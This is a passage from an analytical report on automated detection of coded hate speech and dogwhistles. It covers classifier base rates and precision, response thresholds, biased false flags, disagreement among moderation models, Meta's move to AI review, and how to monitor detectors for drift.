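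Real base rates can be even lower. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful, or about one in 345. That figure covers all hate speech, so hateful dogwhistles must be rarer.

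The researchers then tested detectors on these samples. They measured average precision, which is low when many harmless tweets score above the hateful ones. The best classifier for each language scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. A random ordering would score about 0.003. GPT-5.1, which gave yes-or-no answers, found much of the hate but had very low precision. Many of the false alarms were rude tweets that didn't attack a protected group, and others quoted or mentioned hate speech.

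Even so, the classifiers could narrow the search. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In 100,000 tweets, a reviewer who read those 3,200 would find about 145 hateful ones, or one in 22, compared with one in 345 among all the tweets.

Reviewing the highest-scoring posts first may not work as well for dogwhistles. Perspective, the best classifier in all eight languages, gave encoded antisemitism much lower scores than explicit antisemitism in Mihaljević and Steffen's test. Reviewers working in that order will see open abuse first and may never reach the coded posts.

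### Choosing a response

Whether a flag justifies a response depends on how much harm the response does when the flag is wrong and how much good it does when the flag is right:

precision needed = harm of a false flag ÷ (harm of a false flag + benefit of a true one)

If one wrong removal does as much harm as nine correct removals do good, the detector needs a precision of at least 90%. The ratios in the table are examples, and a platform would have to choose its own.

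| Response | Effect of a false flag | Harm compared with benefit | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Silences an innocent writer | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Reduced reach | Hides the post from many readers, perhaps without the writer knowing | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Human review | Wastes a reviewer's time | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Note on the account | Makes later posts look more suspicious | 9 to 1 | 90% |
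| Research only | Distorts a count | – | Any, if the error rates are known |

By these standards, the detector with the second check could flag posts for human review but should not remove or hide anything by itself. Without the second check, reviewers would read about 33 posts for each coded one. In either case, reviewers have to know the code to recognize that a flag is correct.

Hartmann and colleagues list other responses, including warning labels, age limits and temporary holds. They also describe a compromise in which software handles the clear cases and people judge posts that score close to the cut-off. That helps only if the difficult posts score near the cut-off. In Mihaljević and Steffen's test, "The Holocaust did not happen" scored 0.07, so this system would have published it without review.

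Tonneau and colleagues suggest reducing the reach of hateful posts to limit exposure while preserving free expression. This is milder than removal, but writers who don't know that their posts' reach has been reduced can't appeal. Twitter's policy allowed this in 2022, yet the researchers found no sign that the platform had limited the reach of the most violent hate speech. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

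They also simulated a review queue that ranked tweets by hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the number of early likes, replies and shares. A tweet with a score of 0.3 and 100 reactions would come ahead of one with a score of 0.9 and two reactions. Popular coded posts might therefore reach a reviewer despite their low scores.

With as many moderators as Twitter had reported, the simulated queue prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The simulation assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read, but they are much less likely to recognise dogwhistles than open hate speech.

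False flags accumulate on a person's account even when each one only adds a note and leaves the post alone. Even with the second check, the example system wrongly flags 0.13% of innocent posts. If errors were random, someone who writes 500 innocent posts in a year would have a 48% chance of at least one false flag. But errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a historian who writes about antisemitism, so a platform should not treat several flags on one account as independent evidence.

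Researchers who only want to count coded posts can correct for a detector's errors:

true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (recall − false-flag rate)

In the example without the second check, the detector flags 13.335% of posts, so the formula gives 0.335 ÷ 67, or 0.5%, which is correct. But a small error in the false-flag rate can change the result a lot. If that rate were really 12.5% instead of 13%, the same flags would mean that 1.2% of posts were coded, more than double the estimate.

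### Who bears the false flags

A detector can have an acceptable average false-flag rate and still flag one group's innocent posts far too often. Suppose a minority writes 5% of all innocent posts, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of the minority's innocent posts but only 1% of innocent posts overall. Its rate for everyone else is then about 0.53%, so an innocent post by a member of the minority is about 19 times as likely to be flagged. A test can reveal this only if it reports the false-flag rate for each group.

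Dialect is one cause of false flags. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that models for detecting hate speech may penalise speakers of African American English. Hartmann and colleagues describe a finding by Sap's team that surface features of this dialect correlated more strongly with hate speech than did features of what the team called white-aligned English. A detector can learn this correlation and treat the dialect itself as a sign of hate speech.

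The problem persists in language models. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) reports that adding explicit or implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to a text changed some of the hate speech labels that four language models gave. How often the labels changed depended on the ethnicity, the kind of sign and the size of the model. Knowing who is speaking can be good evidence about a dogwhistle, as Henderson and McCready argue, but a model may use the same information to judge people by their ethnicity.

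Some detectors also flag almost any mention of certain groups. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jews. Half of the sentences were harmless, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. If a site removed everything this service flagged, a Jewish organisation would struggle to post about its own events there.

Members of targeted groups also use hostile words among themselves, and some have reclaimed slurs. Slurs are not dogwhistles, but a reclaimed slur raises a similar difficulty because its meaning depends on who is speaking. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied 300 posts that each contained one of three such slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, assuming that its author belonged to the group. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed.

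Chance and Chang compared these labels with the judgements of eight language models, four of them built for moderation. Agreement was poor, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. For the N-word, nearly every system agreed with the community less often than expected by chance. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged all the reclaimed posts as harmful. Its developers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, so the result mainly shows that it is unsuitable for this task.

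Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some models and made others worse. Adding a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rules raised ShieldGemma's F-score from 0.45 to 0.64, but it also made the model more lenient towards derogatory posts, so the model would probably miss more real abuse. Most of the models tested were from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But no model can be sure from the text alone that an author belongs to the group, so a model that doesn't assume membership can reasonably disagree with the annotators.

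A system that acts on every coded expression, hostile or not, would also punish people who use codes to escape censorship. Firoozfar and colleagues give the example of a creator who wrote "pornstar" with three emojis, when a TikTok search for the word itself returned no results.

### When moderation models disagree

One system can rate a sentence as hateful while another rates it as acceptable. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most began "All [group] are [insult]" or "Some [group] are [insult]", and nearly all of those went on to encourage hostility, exclusion or violence. The researchers used the same insults for each of 125 groups, including religions, races, occupations and political movements. The table shows average hate scores, from 0 to 1, for hostile sentences about two of these groups.

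| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's service gave the lowest score for one group and the second highest for the other, so general leniency does not explain the low score. Some disagreement about "woke people" is reasonable because many platforms do not protect political groups from insults.

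The systems' scores also differ more than their decisions do. OpenAI's service seemed to flag anything above about 0.40, while Mistral's used a cut-off of about 0.63. A score of 0.5 would therefore count as hateful in OpenAI's system but acceptable in Mistral's. A platform that changes supplier but keeps its old cut-off could greatly alter what it removes without changing its rules.

The systems' scores differed most for friendly sentences that contained a slur or named an extremist group. For positive statements using racial slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, depending on the slur, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them 0.02. Praise for white nationalists is arguably hateful even when pleasantly worded, so a low score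 is not always correct.

Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that their templates cannot reproduce coded language. Su and colleagues' test gives a better idea of how much models disagree on it, since four of its models recognised between 5.2% and 70.8% of the hateful posts that named a group in code. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, but a platform choosing between current systems would still be wise to test them on its own posts and have a person review the posts they disagree on. Agreement between two systems is weaker evidence than it seems if both learned from similar data.

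### Language models at Meta

In 2025, Meta was using language models mainly to recheck some of the decisions its older moderation systems had made. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company was testing more advanced tools built on large language models and planned to rely less on outside moderators. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said that it would introduce the new systems "once we’ve seen them consistently perform better than our current methods" and that people would continue to guide the process.

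*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a company statement that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that this share could exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The 90% figure refers to review work, not the number of staff.

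In November 2026, Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting on violations, and found 10% more violations. Employees called the change a mess, saying that the systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get wrongful removals reversed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both accounts.

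Both could be true, because Meta's figures are averages. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 50 of them on coded posts. A system that makes 870 mistakes, 100 of them on coded posts, makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on coded posts. To show that its systems handle dogwhistles well, Meta would have to publish separate error rates for coded posts in each language.

CyberWell, an outside group, raised similar concerns in its 2026 comment to the Oversight Board, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. The comment lists the need to interpret context among the remaining problems. It also mentions inconsistent action against accounts with large audiences that repeatedly spread hateful content.

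### Noticing that a detector is out of date

A detector can become less accurate when people change their codes or its developer changes the model. Firoozfar and colleagues note that users can replace a code word once others recognise it. The old term may then appear mostly in news reports and counter-speech, so a glossary match becomes more likely to be a false positive.

A platform can look for this by recording, for each term, how many flags its reviewers confirm. The example system with the second check produces 369 flags per 100,000 posts, and 65% of those flags are right. With that many flags, chance alone would rarely move that percentage by more than five points, so a fall to 55% would be worth investigating. If the fall comes from one term, the platform can stop acting on flags for that term while someone reviews its entry.

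Missed codes are harder to notice. In the example without the second check, only about one unflagged post in 870 is coded, so finding them by reading a random sample would take a long time. It is faster to check upheld user reports about posts the detector didn't flag, and recent posts from forums where new codes tend to appear first. If a growing share of the hostile posts on those forums contains no listed term, the glossary is probably out of date. A sharp drop in matches for an old term is another sign, if the community is still active.

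A team can detect changes in the model itself by scoring the same few thousand posts every month. Because the posts don't change, any general shift in their scores must come from the software. This would have revealed the unannounced changes to Perspective that Pozzobon and colleagues found. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, cites their work as a reason to monitor moderation systems continuously, and notes that a model can lose older abilities when developers adapt it to new policies or threats. After an update, the team should therefore test the detector on old codes as well as new ones, and check whether its cut-off still gives the precision the chosen response needs.
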